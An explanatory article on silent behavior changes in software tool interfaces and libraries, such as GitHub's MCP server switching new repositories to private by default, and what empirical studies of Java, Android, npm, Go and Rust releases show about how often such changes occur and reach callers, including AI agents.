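# How often tool interfaces change meaning without breaking, and what that implies for AI agents

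## What it means for a tool to change without breaking

A software tool can change so that it still accepts an old request but does something different with it. Programmers have dealt with such changes for decades in *libraries*, packages of code that other programs reuse, and in *web APIs*, sets of functions that online services offer to other programs. AI agents now face the same problem. An *agent* is a language model that calls software tools in a loop. For example, it requests a file, reads what comes back, requests an edit, and continues until it finishes the task. The model bases each request on the information it has about the tool. If the tool has changed but still accepts the request, the model gets no error message showing that this information is out of date.

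How often this happens depends on what counts as a change, and the easiest way to see the possible definitions is to trace a single call.

### From definition to effect

Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), the common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Its main software development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the post announcing the protocol's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). GitHub, the code-hosting site, has a widely known MCP server. One of the server's tools, `create_repository`, makes a new repository, which stores a project's code and its history.

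Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a repository called test-repo. Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), describes the steps that follow. The host, which is the application that runs the model, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a *tool definition* for each tool. The model needs the definition's name, its description in ordinary language, and its *input schema*, which lists the arguments and their allowed values in machine-readable form. The schema for `create_repository` lists one required argument, `name`, and several optional ones, including `private`. The host shows these definitions to the model, which writes a call consisting of the tool's name and some arguments, here just `name: test-repo`. The host sends this call to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server then runs the *implementation*, which is the code that does the work.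 The model never sees this code, only the result.

Very little links a tool's definition to its implementation. The definition has no field for a version number, and neither does the call. Kim and Kang (2026) note in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that the call does not identify the definition the model read or the code that will run. Since the July revision, any running copy of a server can also handle any request, so the copy that executes the call may not be the one that supplied the definition.

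### What can happen to an old call

Suppose the server's developers release a new version, and a *caller* (any program or agent that uses a library function, web API or tool) repeats a call that used to work.

A change is a *loud break* if it makes an old call fail with an error. The server may reject the call because the tool no longer exists or because a previously optional argument is now required. MCP has a protocol error for an unknown tool. For invalid input, the server returns a result flagged as an error, with a message the model can use to correct the call. The specification's example is a message saying that a departure date must be in the future.

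The call may also do exactly what it did before, in which case the release has changed nothing for this caller. If the server accepts the call but returns a different result, or does something different to the data it stores, the release has made a *silent change*.

These labels depend on both the change and the call. A single release can reject one caller's request, change what another's does and leave a third's unaffected. The research literature mostly classifies changes differently. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, defines a breaking change as one that causes existing client code to fail. It counts unexpected return values and changed side effects as failures, along with compilation errors and exceptions. A published count of "breaking changes" may therefore include both loud breaks and silent changes, and only some studies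 separate them.

### A repository that was public and is now private

A change to GitHub's server in June 2026 is a clear example. Until then, `create_repository` made a public repository whenever the call left out `private`, because the code treated a missing value as `false`. SamMorrowDrums (2026) changed the default to private in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, because automated workflows could unintentionally publish source code, configuration files and commit history. The maintainers merged the change on 15 June, and GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 two days later.

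| Value of `private` in the call | Version 1.3.0 | Version 1.4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| left out | public | private |
| `true` | private | private |
| `false` | public | public |

The call that contains only a name is valid on both versions. Kim and Kang ran each version's unmodified code against a recorder that stood in for GitHub's own interface, and confirmed that the same call produced a request for a public repository on 1.3.0 and a private one on 1.4.0.

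For a caller who upgrades, the worst result is a private repository when the user wanted a public one. The reverse mismatch is more dangerous. A model that has read the 1.4.0 definition can correctly omit `private` to create a private repository, but if the call reaches a server still running 1.3.0, the repository will be public. Ordinary operations can cause this. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the server behind a load balancer that chose among them at random. Every call that the model had written from the new definition and the balancer sent to an old copy requested a public repository. In another test, they rolled all the copies back to 1.3.0 while calls were waiting to be sent, and all of those calls changed meaning. Sending each client to the same copy every time removed the mismatch, and writing `private: true` in the call made it harmless.

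The change in 1.4.0 is a *visible silent change*, meaning that a caller can read the new behavior in the current tool definition or documentation. The old description of the argument was "Whether repo should be private". The new one adds that it "Defaults to true (private) when omitted", and the schema now lists the default as well. But the definitions don't show that this behavior is new. The old text didn't cover what happens when the argument is omitted, so someone comparing only the two definitions could take the edit for a clarification of how the tool had always worked.

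A *hidden silent change* alters what a tool does while its definition and documentation stay the same. One of the example tools in the MCP specification returns a temperature as a number, which its definition describes as degrees Celsius. If a new implementation returned Fahrenheit instead, 22.5 would become 72.5, but the definition would be unchanged and the result would still pass the automatic check against the schema because it is a number. Kim and Kang found gaps between definition and code in a Git server and a database server, each of which had releases with matching definitions where one release carried out a call that the other refused.

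Under MCP, servers should notify subscribed clients when the list of tools changes. The notice doesn't describe what changed, and the rule doesn't apply when a server changes a tool's implementation but not its definition, because the list stays the same.

### Where an agent's knowledge of a tool sits

A model's knowledge of `create_repository` can come from several places, and they go out of date in different ways.

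Some of an agent's information about a tool comes from training. A model may have learned about GitHub's tools from documentation and code collected before a certain date, which doesn't cover later changes. Some comes from stored documentation, such as a saved copy of a manual page or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer writes for an agent). MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a design note from a small developer of MCP tools, treats the system prompt as a separate problem because it can be months old while the tool's schema is up to date. An agent may also have its own notes and history, which record what earlier calls did. Finally, the host fetches the tool's current definition from the server.

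| Source of the agent's knowledge | After a visible silent change | After a hidden silent change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Wrong, unless the model reads the new definition and prefers it to memory | Wrong, and no text corrects it |
| Stored documentation | Wrong until someone fetches a new copy | Wrong if it covers the behavior; a new copy is no better |
| Own notes and history | Wrong until the agent checks them against the new definition | Wrong until the agent sees a result that does not fit |
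| Current definition | Right, once the host has fetched it again | Wrong if it described the old behavior, otherwise no help |

Even the definition a client treats as current may be slightly out of date. Under the caching rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server attaches a time limit to its list of tools, five minutes in the example given, and the client may keep using its stored list until the limit runs out or a change notice arrives. A five-minute delay usually doesn't matter, but it does when a rollout happens in the middle of a task.

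Notes and history differ from the rest because they record how a tool behaved, not how it was described. An agent that had used version 1.3.0 could know that a call with only a name creates a public repository, which the definition did not mention. A change in that undocumented behavior would make the knowledge wrong, but the record would still have some value because the agent could compare new results with old ones when there is no new text to read.

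### What version numbers promise

Software developers have a convention, *semantic versioning*, for warning callers about such changes. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* defines a version number as having the form major.minor.patch. Developers raise the major number for an incompatible change, the minor number for a compatible addition, and the patch number when they only fix bugs compatibly. A developer whose program needs version 3.1.0 of a package can then allow any version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0, and expect the program to keep working.

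The promise covers only the "public API" that the developers have declared, either in documentation or in the code itself. It does not apply below version 1.0.0, where anything may change at any time. It also depends on developers recognizing an incompatible change when they make one. Chen and colleagues conclude from their review that version numbers alone are not a reliable sign that an upgrade is safe.

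Under this convention, version 1.4.0 was a minor release after 1.3.0, so old calls should have kept working. They did, in the sense that the server accepted them. Many agents would not have seen the version number, because it is not part of the tool definition. GitHub also runs a remote copy of the server, which it recommends as the easiest way to start, and anyone who connects to it gets whichever version GitHub has deployed.

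### Contract or reliance

Whether 1.4.0 was an incompatible release depends on what determines the meaning of a call, which people disagreed about long before agents existed. Some hold that a call means what the documentation promises, so its meaning changes only when the tool departs from those promises. Others hold that it means whatever callers have come to rely on.

The case for the contract is that developers have to be able to change something. Lam, Dietrich and Pearce (2020), in *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning*, point out that a contract binds the provider on what it covers and leaves the provider free to change everything else. Callers also benefit because they know which behavior is safe to build on. Semantic versioning takes the same approach. It defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects incorrect behavior, and the declared API determines what counts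 as incorrect.

The case for reliance rests on Hyrum's law, an observation named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behavior, whatever the contract promises. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers concludes from this that a project finds out it has broken compatibility when people complain. Feathers also acknowledges a drawback, that users can force a project to preserve behavior it never wanted. Complaints are also a weak test for silent changes, because they only come from people who have noticed.

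The two views differ most over bug fixes. Suppose a function is documented to return prices with tax, but a bug makes it return them without tax, and some callers add the tax themselves. When the developers fix the bug, those callers charge tax twice. Under the contract view, the function's meaning hasn't changed and the fix belongs in a patch release, but under the reliance view, the meaning has changed for every caller that had adapted to the bug. An agent that learned the function from its documentation would be wrong before the fix and right after it, while an agent that learned from its own past results would go from right to wrong, and neither would see an error.

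People who judge changes against the contract also acknowledge this. Lam, Dietrich and Pearce accept that a fix that brings a program closer to its contract can still be a breaking change. According to SemVer's FAQ, a major release may be best when restoring the intended behavior would seriously affect a very large audience, even though the fix could strictly count as a patch.

The GitHub change is harder to classify than the tax example because the old definition didn't specify what happened when `private` was missing. If the definition is the contract, version 1.4.0 didn't break it. But the project's own tests had checked that a call with minimal arguments requested a public repository, and the developers had to rewrite that test. Anyone who considers behavior enforced by the code part of the declared API could therefore say the change broke the contract too. If the standard is what callers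 relied on, the answer depends on the caller, since the change altered the call's meaning for those who counted on public repositories but matched what others had already assumed.

*Backwards compatibility*, Google's guidance for its own developers, takes a position between the two. It requires that minor and patch releases not break existing client code, and warns that it is not always clear which changes are compatible. It also tells developers not to make visible changes to undocumented behavior that are likely to break "reasonable user code". Applying this rule takes judgment, the guidance says, and a broad enough reading would forbid any change.

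Under the strictest form of reliance, even a small difference in speed counts as a change of meaning, and nearly every release contains one. A standard that counted only departures from the tool's definition would miss the GitHub case, where the same call can make a repository public or private. The definition of a silent change depends only on whether the call's result or effect differs, regardless of whether the old behavior was a promise, an accident or a bug. This count includes fixes that most callers would welcome, so silent changes outnumber the ones that do harm. By how much depends on what callers were relying on, which the developers who make the change usually cannot see.

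## How many library functions change behavior in each release

Software libraries offer the best evidence on how often silent changes happen, because their old versions stay available and researchers can compare any two of them. Researchers usually compare *release pairs*, which are two successive versions of one package. They can then report the share of functions that changed in a release, the share of releases in which at least one function changed, or the share of libraries with at least one such release.

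The rate of change depends on whether you count functions or releases. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared successive versions of 21 widely used Java libraries. It counted functions whose signature (the name, parameters and return type that a caller's code has to match) had a breaking change, and functions that kept their signature but behaved differently. In patch releases, about 1.5% of functions fell into one of these groups, but 34% of patch releases contained at least one such function. 19 of the 21 libraries had at least one such release.

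The rate per release is higher because a release counts as changed if even one function changes. If each of a library's *n* functions had the same independent probability *p* of changing, a release would change at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1.5%, a library of 100 functions would change something in 78% of its releases, and a library of 3,000 functions in practically all. The release pairs in the Java study averaged about 3,000 functions, yet two-thirds of the patch releases had no break, so the changes must come in clusters. One likely reason is that many public functions depend on the same internal code, so one edit can change them all.

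The rate per library also depends on how much history a study covers. *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023) describes a scan of the 1,000 most-downloaded Rust packages, covering about 14 releases per package. A signature checker found a violation of semantic versioning in about 1 in 30 releases, but in about 1 in 6 packages. If every release had been equally likely to contain a violation, about 38% of the packages would have had at least one, so some packages must have had several.

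A caller that uses only a few functions needs the rate per function, because the 34% figure usually far overstates that caller's risk from a patch release.

### How Sembid detects a change in behavior

Few studies measure changes in behavior. Chen and colleagues found that, of 21 papers on the nature of breaking changes, 18 examined signatures and 9 examined behavior. They attribute this to changed behavior being harder to find, since it takes tests or human inspection, while a program can list changed signatures by comparing two versions. Zhang and colleagues built Sembid, a tool that looks for changed behavior by analyzing the code without running it.

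The study began with 180 known cases. In 86% of them, the change was in an internal method that the public function called, rather than in the public function itself. In one case, between versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the Java networking library httpcore, the developers changed an `if` to a `while`, which could make a decoder loop forever at the end of its input. They did not document the change as breaking, and the project's unit tests did not catch it.

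To catch such cases, Sembid has to follow the calls inside the library. It works in six steps:

1. Sembid pairs up the public functions that have identical signatures in both versions. For each one, it traces the internal methods that the function calls, directly or through other methods, down to a limited depth.
2. It finds the methods whose code has changed and groups those that call one another directly. Developers often move code into a new method without altering what it does, and the grouping keeps such a move from looking like a change.
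3. For each group, it works backward from the output, which can be a returned value, a stored field or an exception. It keeps only the calculations and conditions that can affect this output, a technique known as slicing. It also replaces variable names with generic ones, so that renaming a variable makes no difference.
4. It looks for patterns typical of harmless changes, such as an extra condition that rejects invalid input or a new branch for an added feature. Zhang and colleagues drew these patterns from 584 code changes in 25 popular Java projects.
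5. It connects the statements it has kept into one graph for the old version and one for the new, and scores the difference. Harmless patterns are supposed to count for less, but they still count.
6. It checks whether an existing caller could see the difference. An input that the old version accepted must be able to trigger it, and the changed value must travel back up the chain of calls to the public function's output.

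The score in the fifth step comes from a standard method for comparing graphs, the Weisfeiler-Lehman algorithm. Each statement starts with a label for what it does. In every round, the algorithm combines a statement's label with those of its neighbors, so that after *i* rounds the label describes everything up to *i* steps away. Let *d*ᵢ be the number of statements whose labels differ between the versions after round *i*, *h* the number of rounds, and |G| and |G′| the sizes of the two graphs. The score is then

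K = *p* × Σ *d*ᵢ × (*h* − *i* + 1)/*h* ÷ min(|G|, |G′|), summed from *i* = 1 to *h*,

where *p* is an adjustment for harmless patterns. A mismatch in the first round counts in full, and later rounds count for less because they reflect more distant statements. Sembid goes on to the sixth step only if K is above 0.1. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold by trial, since a lower one produced more false alarms and a higher one missed more real changes.

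### How far to trust it

Zhang and colleagues tested Sembid on 308 functions whose behavior had changed and 363 whose code had changed without affecting behavior. They found the 308 by running each old version's unit tests against the new version and recording the failures. Sembid detected 278 of them, or 90.26%. It also raised 64 false alarms, so 81.29% of its reports were correct. A simpler rule that flags every function with any changed code detected 98.05% of the behavior changes, but only 45.41% of its reports were correct.

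Of the 30 changes that Sembid missed, 14 affected what its developers call secondary output, such as debugging messages and written files. Sembid deliberately ignores this output, which is reasonable for most library functions but would be a serious gap for a tool whose purpose is to write a file. Another 7 missed changes looked like harmless patterns, 6 depended on code that Java looks up by name while the program runs, and 3 were too small to reach the threshold. Most false alarms came from many harmless edits adding up or from developers rewriting code without changing what it did.

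*Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) criticizes the method because it measures structure, while a change in behavior may require only one altered condition or a small addition to an output string. The GitHub change that made new repositories private was similarly small, since it altered how the code handled one missing value. The benchmark may understate the problem, because it includes only changes that made a unit test fail.

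A second test avoids that weakness. Zhang and colleagues took one patch release from each of four heavily used libraries, chosen because it contained a behavior change, and determined by hand which of the 3,846 functions had changed. The code had changed in 577 functions, but only 78 behaved differently. Sembid flagged 92 functions as behaving differently and was right about 72, so it missed 6 real changes and its total was still 18% too high. The libraries' own unit tests caught 16 of the 78.

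### What the survey of Java libraries found

Zhang and colleagues then ran Sembid on 546 release pairs (334 patch, 163 minor and 49 major) from the 21 libraries, covering 20 years. The tool compared about 1.6 million pairs of functions. To check signatures, they combined the results of several existing checkers.

| | Patch releases | Minor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that kept their signature but changed behavior | 1.10% | 4.06% |
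| Functions with a signature break | 0.38% | 1.04% |
| Releases with a signature break | 10.45% | 37.42% |
| Releases with changed behavior and no signature break | 23.35% | 26.99% |
| Releases with either | 33.83% | 64.42% |

The survey does not give the share of releases with any change in behavior, because it counts a release that broke both signatures and behavior only under signatures. The share must lie between 23% and 34% for patch releases and between 27% and 64% for minor releases.

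Counted by function, behavior changes were about three times as common as signature breaks in patch releases and four times as common in minor releases. Behavior changes also outnumber other breaks in npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,519 breaking changes there, of which 1,034 (68.1%) concerned behavior. *Who Broke Me?* (2026), a paper on repairing such breaks, reports that npm maintainers had marked these changes as breaking. The count therefore leaves out any changes the maintainers did not notice or announce.

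The figures of 1.10% and 4.06% come closest to measuring the rate of silent change per function, but they need three corrections. First, Sembid overcounts slightly. If its error in the four hand-checked releases is typical, the true rates are about 0.9% and 3.4%.

Sembid also counts functions that now throw an exception, which a caller would usually notice. Chen and colleagues break down 296 behavioral incompatibilities in Java libraries. The returned value changed in 162 cases, the stored state or a side effect changed in 29, and exception behavior changed in 105. If about two-thirds of Sembid's changes are silent, as in that sample, the rates fall to roughly 0.6% per patch release and 2.2% per minor release.

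By contrast, the last correction raises the count. Sembid tries to discount bug fixes, but a fix that alters a result is also a silent change. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 functions whose code had changed but which still passed their old tests. In 137 of them, they found a real change in behavior that the tests had not exercised. Another 180 had changes they judged harmless, mostly fixes and additions. Counting these too would bring the total to 317, which is an upper limit because some additions, such as a new optional branch, don't affect old calls.

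With these corrections combined, a given function in a popular Java library silently changes behavior in roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of patch releases and 2% to 5% of minor releases. These estimates combine samples from different sources, and nobody has measured the rates directly.

These figures are also averages over libraries with very different release practices. Netty, log4j and gson rarely have major or minor releases, so almost all their changes arrive in patches, and a caller who accepts only patch releases gets little protection. Google's Guava had 13 major releases and few patches in seven years, and its version numbers are a much better guide to what has changed.

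### Changed code under unchanged documentation

Sembid does not analyze documentation, so its results do not distinguish visible silent changes from hidden ones. *Identifying and Characterizing Silently-Evolved Methods in the Android API* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied something closer to the hidden kind. The Android API is the set of functions that Google's phone operating system offers to apps, and its official documentation comes from comments in the source code. The study compared ten versions, in nine consecutive pairs, to find methods (Java's term for functions) whose code changed while their signature and comment stayed the same.

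One of them, `getSqlStatementType`, returns the type of database command in a piece of text. Up to version 27 of the API, it classified every command to roll back changes as `STATEMENT_ABORT`. From version 28, it returned `STATEMENT_OTHER` if the command rolled back only to a saved point. The comment in both versions accurately described the method as returning the type of the given statement, but didn't indicate this difference.

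The search found 4,769 such methods, including 2,271 public ones, which apps could call. Two of the researchers read a sample of 562 public methods and classified 363 (64.6%) as changes in meaning. Another 148 were rewrites that did not affect behavior, and 51 remained uncertain. The two readers initially disagreed on 97 cases, so the line between these categories is not sharp. If the sample is representative, nearly 1,500 public methods changed meaning over the nine releases while their comments stayed the same.

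Liu and colleagues do not report how many methods they compared in total, so their results don't give a rate. *A Large-scale Investigation of Semantically Incompatible APIs behind Compatibility Issues* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check. It covers Android from version 4 to version 33, during which the number of public methods grew from about 10,000 to nearly 30,000. Pan, Guo and colleagues used a language model to judge 10,675 cases where a method had changed while its signature stayed the same. The model classified 5,481 of them as changes to the returned value, to exceptions or to both. Over 26 comparisons, that is about 210 per release, or around 1% to 2% of the public methods. But the comparison may have included methods that are not public, so this shows only that the order of magnitude is similar to the Java result. In 4,052 of the 5,481 cases, only the returned value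 changed, which suggests that about three-quarters of the changes would have been silent.

Pan and colleagues also found that comments could mislead the language model. They compared its judgments with human ones on 308 sampled cases. Where the comment had not changed, the model was right 86.1% of the time when given only the code and its annotations, but 79.2% when also given the comment.

The Android search compares only the text of each method, so it misses changes in the internal code that the method calls. Such changes made up 86% of Zhang and colleagues' known cases. The search also skips methods that have no comment or whose comment changed for an unrelated reason. But an unchanged comment does not prove that a change was hidden, since Google could have announced it in release notes, which Liu and colleagues did not search.

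The two studies also define a change in behavior differently. Zhang and colleagues found such changes in 78 of 577 functions with changed code (14%), compared with 64.6% in the Android sample. They counted a change only if it affected the function's output, and they excluded fixes and additions that they considered compatible. Liu and colleagues counted any change in logic that was more than a rewrite. Their sample also covers an operating system's main releases, which probably contain more substantial work than a library's patches.

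Once a comment is out of date, developers rarely update it. Only 80 of the 4,769 methods received a new comment in a later version. Of the public methods, 79% changed silently only once in the period, but one central method did so six times in nine releases.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 1,000 apps from Google's app store and found that 957 used at least one of the 2,271 public methods. The median app used 107. These counts include methods whose code was rewritten without a change in behavior. Whether an app would get different results depends on how it uses the methods.

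### What signature surveys measure

There are much larger studies of function signatures. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule et al., 2021) compared 119,879 release pairs from Maven Central, the main public repository for Java libraries. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu et al., 2023) did the same for 124,532 releases in Go. The most recent figures for Rust come from *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026).

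| Study | Packages | Patch releases with a signature break | Minor releases with a signature break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 21 Java libraries | 10.45% | 37.42% |
| Ochoa and colleagues | Java libraries on Maven Central | 14.6% | 37.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Go libraries on GitHub | 25.1% | 37.9% |
| Hassnain | Rust packages | at least 8.7% | at least 14.9% |

The two Java studies have nearly the same results for minor releases, so Zhang and colleagues' higher totals probably come from looking at behavior rather than from an unusual choice of libraries.

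However, these surveys mostly don't measure silent change. If a library removes a function or adds a required parameter, a Java or Go program that relied on the old signature typically fails to compile or link, so the break is obvious. A library could pass every signature check and still return different results from all its functions.

The exceptions depend on the language. The Go survey counts a changed constant as a break. A constant is a named fixed value, such as a default time limit, and a program that uses it by name will usually still compile after the value changes. Such changes made up 7.4% of the breaks that Li and colleagues found, and many of them would be silent. Java's linker does not report changed constants. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* explains that the Java compiler copies some constants into the calling program, which then keeps the old value until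 someone recompiles it.

The results also depend heavily on the checker and on which packages the researchers include. Ochoa and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier Maven study with a more accurate tool and kept only packages that other projects used. The share of minor releases with a break rose from 35.7% to 50.1%, and the share of major releases doubled from 35.9% to 72.7%, while the share of patch releases hardly changed. Their tool builds on a checker called japicmp, which detected only 65.58% of the incompatibilities in a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite. Some of the incompatibilities it missed involve Java's generic types, which do not affect the kind of compatibility that the Maven survey measured. Li and colleagues checked 100 breaks that the Go tool reported and confirmed 91, but they had no benchmark for measuring how many it missed.

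Hassnain ran a signature checker on a random sample of Rust release pairs, one per package, and then read the code behind every warning. The tool could check 204 minor and patch releases and flagged 31 of them, of which 24 were real breaks that seemed likely to matter. Despite this careful review, the sample was so small that the true rate for minor releases could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Most of those releases also came from packages below version 1.0, for which semantic versioning guarantees no compatibility, although Rust's package manager applies its own compatibility rule.

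The combined rate in this audit was 11.8%, more than three times that of the earlier scan of popular Rust packages, which used an early version of the same tool. Hassnain found that rules added to the tool since 2023 accounted for little of the gap. The earlier scan also covered only popular packages, included many releases of each, and confirmed each break with code that failed. Hassnain did not test which of these differences mattered.

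Signature breaks have become rarer. In Maven Central, the share of minor and patch releases with a break fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. In Go, it fell from 36.3% in September 2018 to 7.8% in March 2023. Neither survey can show whether silent changes declined too. Developers can run a signature checker before each release and fix what it reports, but the checker can't detect a change that leaves every signature intact.

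## How many of these changes reach a caller

Most changes to a library don't affect most of its callers. A program typically uses only some of a library's functions, as *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) explains, and may never use a changed function in the way the change affects. For example, the `_.sample()` function in the JavaScript library lodash picks items at random from a list. In version 3.10.1, a caller could pass a count, so asking for three items returned a list of three. In version 4.17.21, the function ignores the count and returns a single item. A caller who never passed a count gets a single item from both versions.

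*Who Broke Me?* describes a caller that did depend on the count. The chat-bot plugin hubot-coffeepoll, which runs polls about coffee shops, requested three candidate venues. After the upgrade, the call still ran because JavaScript doesn't check the number of arguments. But it returned one item instead of a list, and the plugin stored an empty list of candidates. Six of the plugin's tests failed, and the error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

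A caller that uses several changed functions may have trouble with only one. *Who Broke Me?* collects 100 broken upgrades. In these, a failing test used a median of five functions from the upgraded library. The upgrade had changed a median of three of them, but only one caused the failure.

Most of the older evidence on reach concerns signatures. Ochoa and colleagues summarize earlier work in which 14% of class deprecations and 7% of method deprecations affected other projects (a deprecation is a notice that developers plan to remove something). They also cite a study that found breaking changes are more likely in the parts of a library that callers don't use. *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018) concludes that 39% of the changes studied might affect callers. The researchers watched the daily edits to Java libraries and emailed developers who had made breaking changes.

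Some researchers have traced changes in behavior by running callers' tests after an upgrade, which misses changes the tests don't check. Others have searched callers' code for functions known to have changed, which also counts callers that the change doesn't harm.

### Why 68% is not a frequency

The npm figure of 68.1% is the share of breaking changes that concerned behavior. It doesn't measure how often behavior changes or how often a change reaches a caller. Kong, Liu and colleagues compiled it for *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*. They randomly sampled 381 npm projects with more than 50 stars on GitHub and searched for commits (recorded edits to the code) that developers had declared breaking. They found 5,242, and had 2,724 left after discarding those that didn't change JavaScript code, had very long messages or declared several breaks at once.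 They then kept the 1,519 whose documentation explained why the developers had made the change, and classified 1,034 of these as changes in behavior.

The 68.1% is therefore a share of the breaks that maintainers noticed, declared and explained. To measure how often breaks occur, Kong and colleagues would have had to divide the number of breaks by the total number of releases or functions, including those that didn't break. If every project had made twice as many breaking changes of each kind, the share would still be 68.1%. The figure probably also understates the role of behavior, because developers are much more likely to change a result by accident than to remove a function without noticing.

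The sample is more useful as a guide to what developers change. Kong and colleagues describe four main types of behavioral change, which together account for 555 of the 1,034:

| What changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| How the code handles the values of an option | 231 |
| What happens when the caller leaves a value out | 203 |
| What a function returns | 79 |
| How the code handles errors | 42 |

The 203 cases in the second row are the same kind of change as GitHub's switch to private repositories. Not all the cases in the table are silent, since a function that stops supporting an option may reject the old call.

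Kong and colleagues also measured how often edits to a library broke the library's own tests. They sampled 16,371 commits from the same projects and ran each project's existing tests on the code before and after the edit. In 173 cases, or about 1%, tests that had passed now failed. This count includes failures for any reason and doesn't measure how often callers had a problem.

### Upgrades that make callers' tests fail

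In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021) studied the callers, using a random sample of 384 npm packages that had tests and depended on other packages. For each release, they worked out which versions of its direct dependencies npm would have installed at the time, and ran the tests if any of those versions had changed since the previous release. Of the 3,230 releases they tested, 1,276 failed. They traced the failures by hand and attributed 479 to the package's own code, 261 to an outside resource that had disappeared, and 450 (13.9% of the releases tested) to a dependency.

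These failures affected 45 of the 384 packages (11.7%) at least once. Many releases of a package failed for the same reason, so the 450 failures resulted from 64 cases of a dependency breaking a package. Only 51 of the 1,909 dependencies (2.6%) had broken a package.

Of the 64 cases, 28 came from minor releases and 28 from patch releases, about 44% each and 87.5% together, but Kong and colleagues cite 44% as the combined figure. The combined share is high partly because Venturini and colleagues set out to study updates that npm accepts automatically, which by default are minor and patch releases. Three cases came from major releases, which reached the package through another dependency. Supposedly compatible releases do break callers, but these figures are not evidence that major releases are safer.

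Callers may not know about the package that caused the problem. In 37 of the 64 cases (57.8%), that package was a dependency of a dependency. Chen and colleagues conclude from their wider review that such indirect dependencies are the largest source of breaks that affect callers.

Some of the 64 cases were silent changes. For example, Terser, a program that compresses JavaScript code, began wrapping certain functions in parentheses by default in version 4.3.0. Calls to Terser still returned normally, but the tests of the assetgraph-builder package failed because they looked for text without the parentheses. Changed features like this one were the largest category, with 25 cases. Other cases, such as a renamed function and a missing file, caused errors. Venturini and colleagues did not count how many of the 64 cases involved calls that returned normally.

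A larger study of Java provides a way to separate exceptions from changed results. Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, started with 8,086 projects whose tests all passed. They updated each outdated dependency separately to its latest stable version and set aside updates that broke compilation. They ran failing tests ten times to exclude those that fail at random, and also excluded failures caused by incompatible signatures that the compiler had missed. Of 30,548 updates, 704 (2.30%) still had a failing test that they attributed to changed behavior.

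| Type of release | Updates | Updates that broke tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 6,584 | 232 | 3.52% |
| Minor | 14,856 | 336 | 2.26% |
| Patch | 7,945 | 127 | 1.60% |

These are rates per update, and one update could skip many releases, so the rates per release must be lower. In one case, 219 patch releases had passed the caller's tests before a later version broke them. Of the 704 broken updates, 305 involved a library that the project used only for testing, so those changes may not have affected the finished program.

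The 704 updates produced 1,043 distinct test failures. In 618 of them (59.35%), the test stopped with an exception or another error. In the other 425 (40.65%), an assertion failed, meaning that the actual result didn't match the expected one. A failed assertion is the clearer sign of a silent change, because the code ran but gave a different answer. For example, version 1.8.1 of jsoup, a library for processing web pages, began ending some HTML tags with `>` where version 1.7.3 had written `/>`, so a test that compared the exact text would fail. If the 704 updates divide in the same proportion as the failures, about 0.9% of all updates contained a silent change that a test caught.

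Some of the exceptions probably began as silent changes too. Only 146 of the 618 errors arose in the updated library, and 144 arose in the caller's own code. The most common exception, with 128 cases, was the one Java throws when code tries to use a missing value. This can happen if a library function starts returning nothing and the caller still tries to use the result.

*BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) gives a very different breakdown. It collects 571 dependency updates that reliably broke the build, the automatic process of compiling and testing a program, in 153 Java projects.

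| Why the build failed | Updates |
|---|---|
| The code did not compile | 243 (43%) |
| A test failed | 188 (33%) |
| The update violated one of the project's own rules about dependencies | 121 (21%) |
| The new version conflicted with a locked list of versions | 14 (2%) |
| The build tool could not find the new version | 5 (1%) |

Tests in this collection often failed for reasons other than changed behavior. In 68 updates, they failed because a class was missing, an obvious break that appeared only when the program ran. Assertions failed in 60 updates, about a tenth of the collection. Reyes and colleagues included only updates that had failed a build, so their data leave out silent changes that passed the tests and can't show how often updates cause trouble.

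### Why failing tests undercount silent changes

Many callers have no tests that could catch a change. Jayasuriya and colleagues considered 17,611 Java projects and excluded 43.25% of them for having no tests. In npm, about half of the packages with dependencies had a test script, and Venturini and colleagues drew their sample from that half.

A test also has to run the changed function, give it an input that triggers the change, and check the part of the result that differs. When Kong and colleagues ran libraries' own tests on 2,724 breaking changes that developers had declared, the tests missed 19% of them. In one missed change, a library for GitHub's interface dropped an option for following redirects. The difference appears only when a server redirects a request, and no test covered that case. Callers' tests would probably miss more, because they mainly check the caller's code.

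Tests also catch exceptions more easily than changed results. Any test that runs the code stops at an exception, but a different value goes unnoticed unless an assertion covers it. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of Java incompatibilities from a study by Mostafa and colleagues, exceptions made up only 35.5%. In the callers' tests that Jayasuriya and colleagues ran, exceptions and similar errors made up 59%.

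If the updates contained the same mix of changes as Mostafa's sample, and the callers' tests caught every exception, then there were about 64 silent changes for every 36 exceptions, and the tests caught only about 24 of the 64. Silent changes would then have reached callers in about 2.5% of updates instead of 0.9%. Nobody has tested either assumption. The second overstates what the tests catch, since they must miss some exceptions too, and the first may be wrong because callers may use functions with a different mix of changes.

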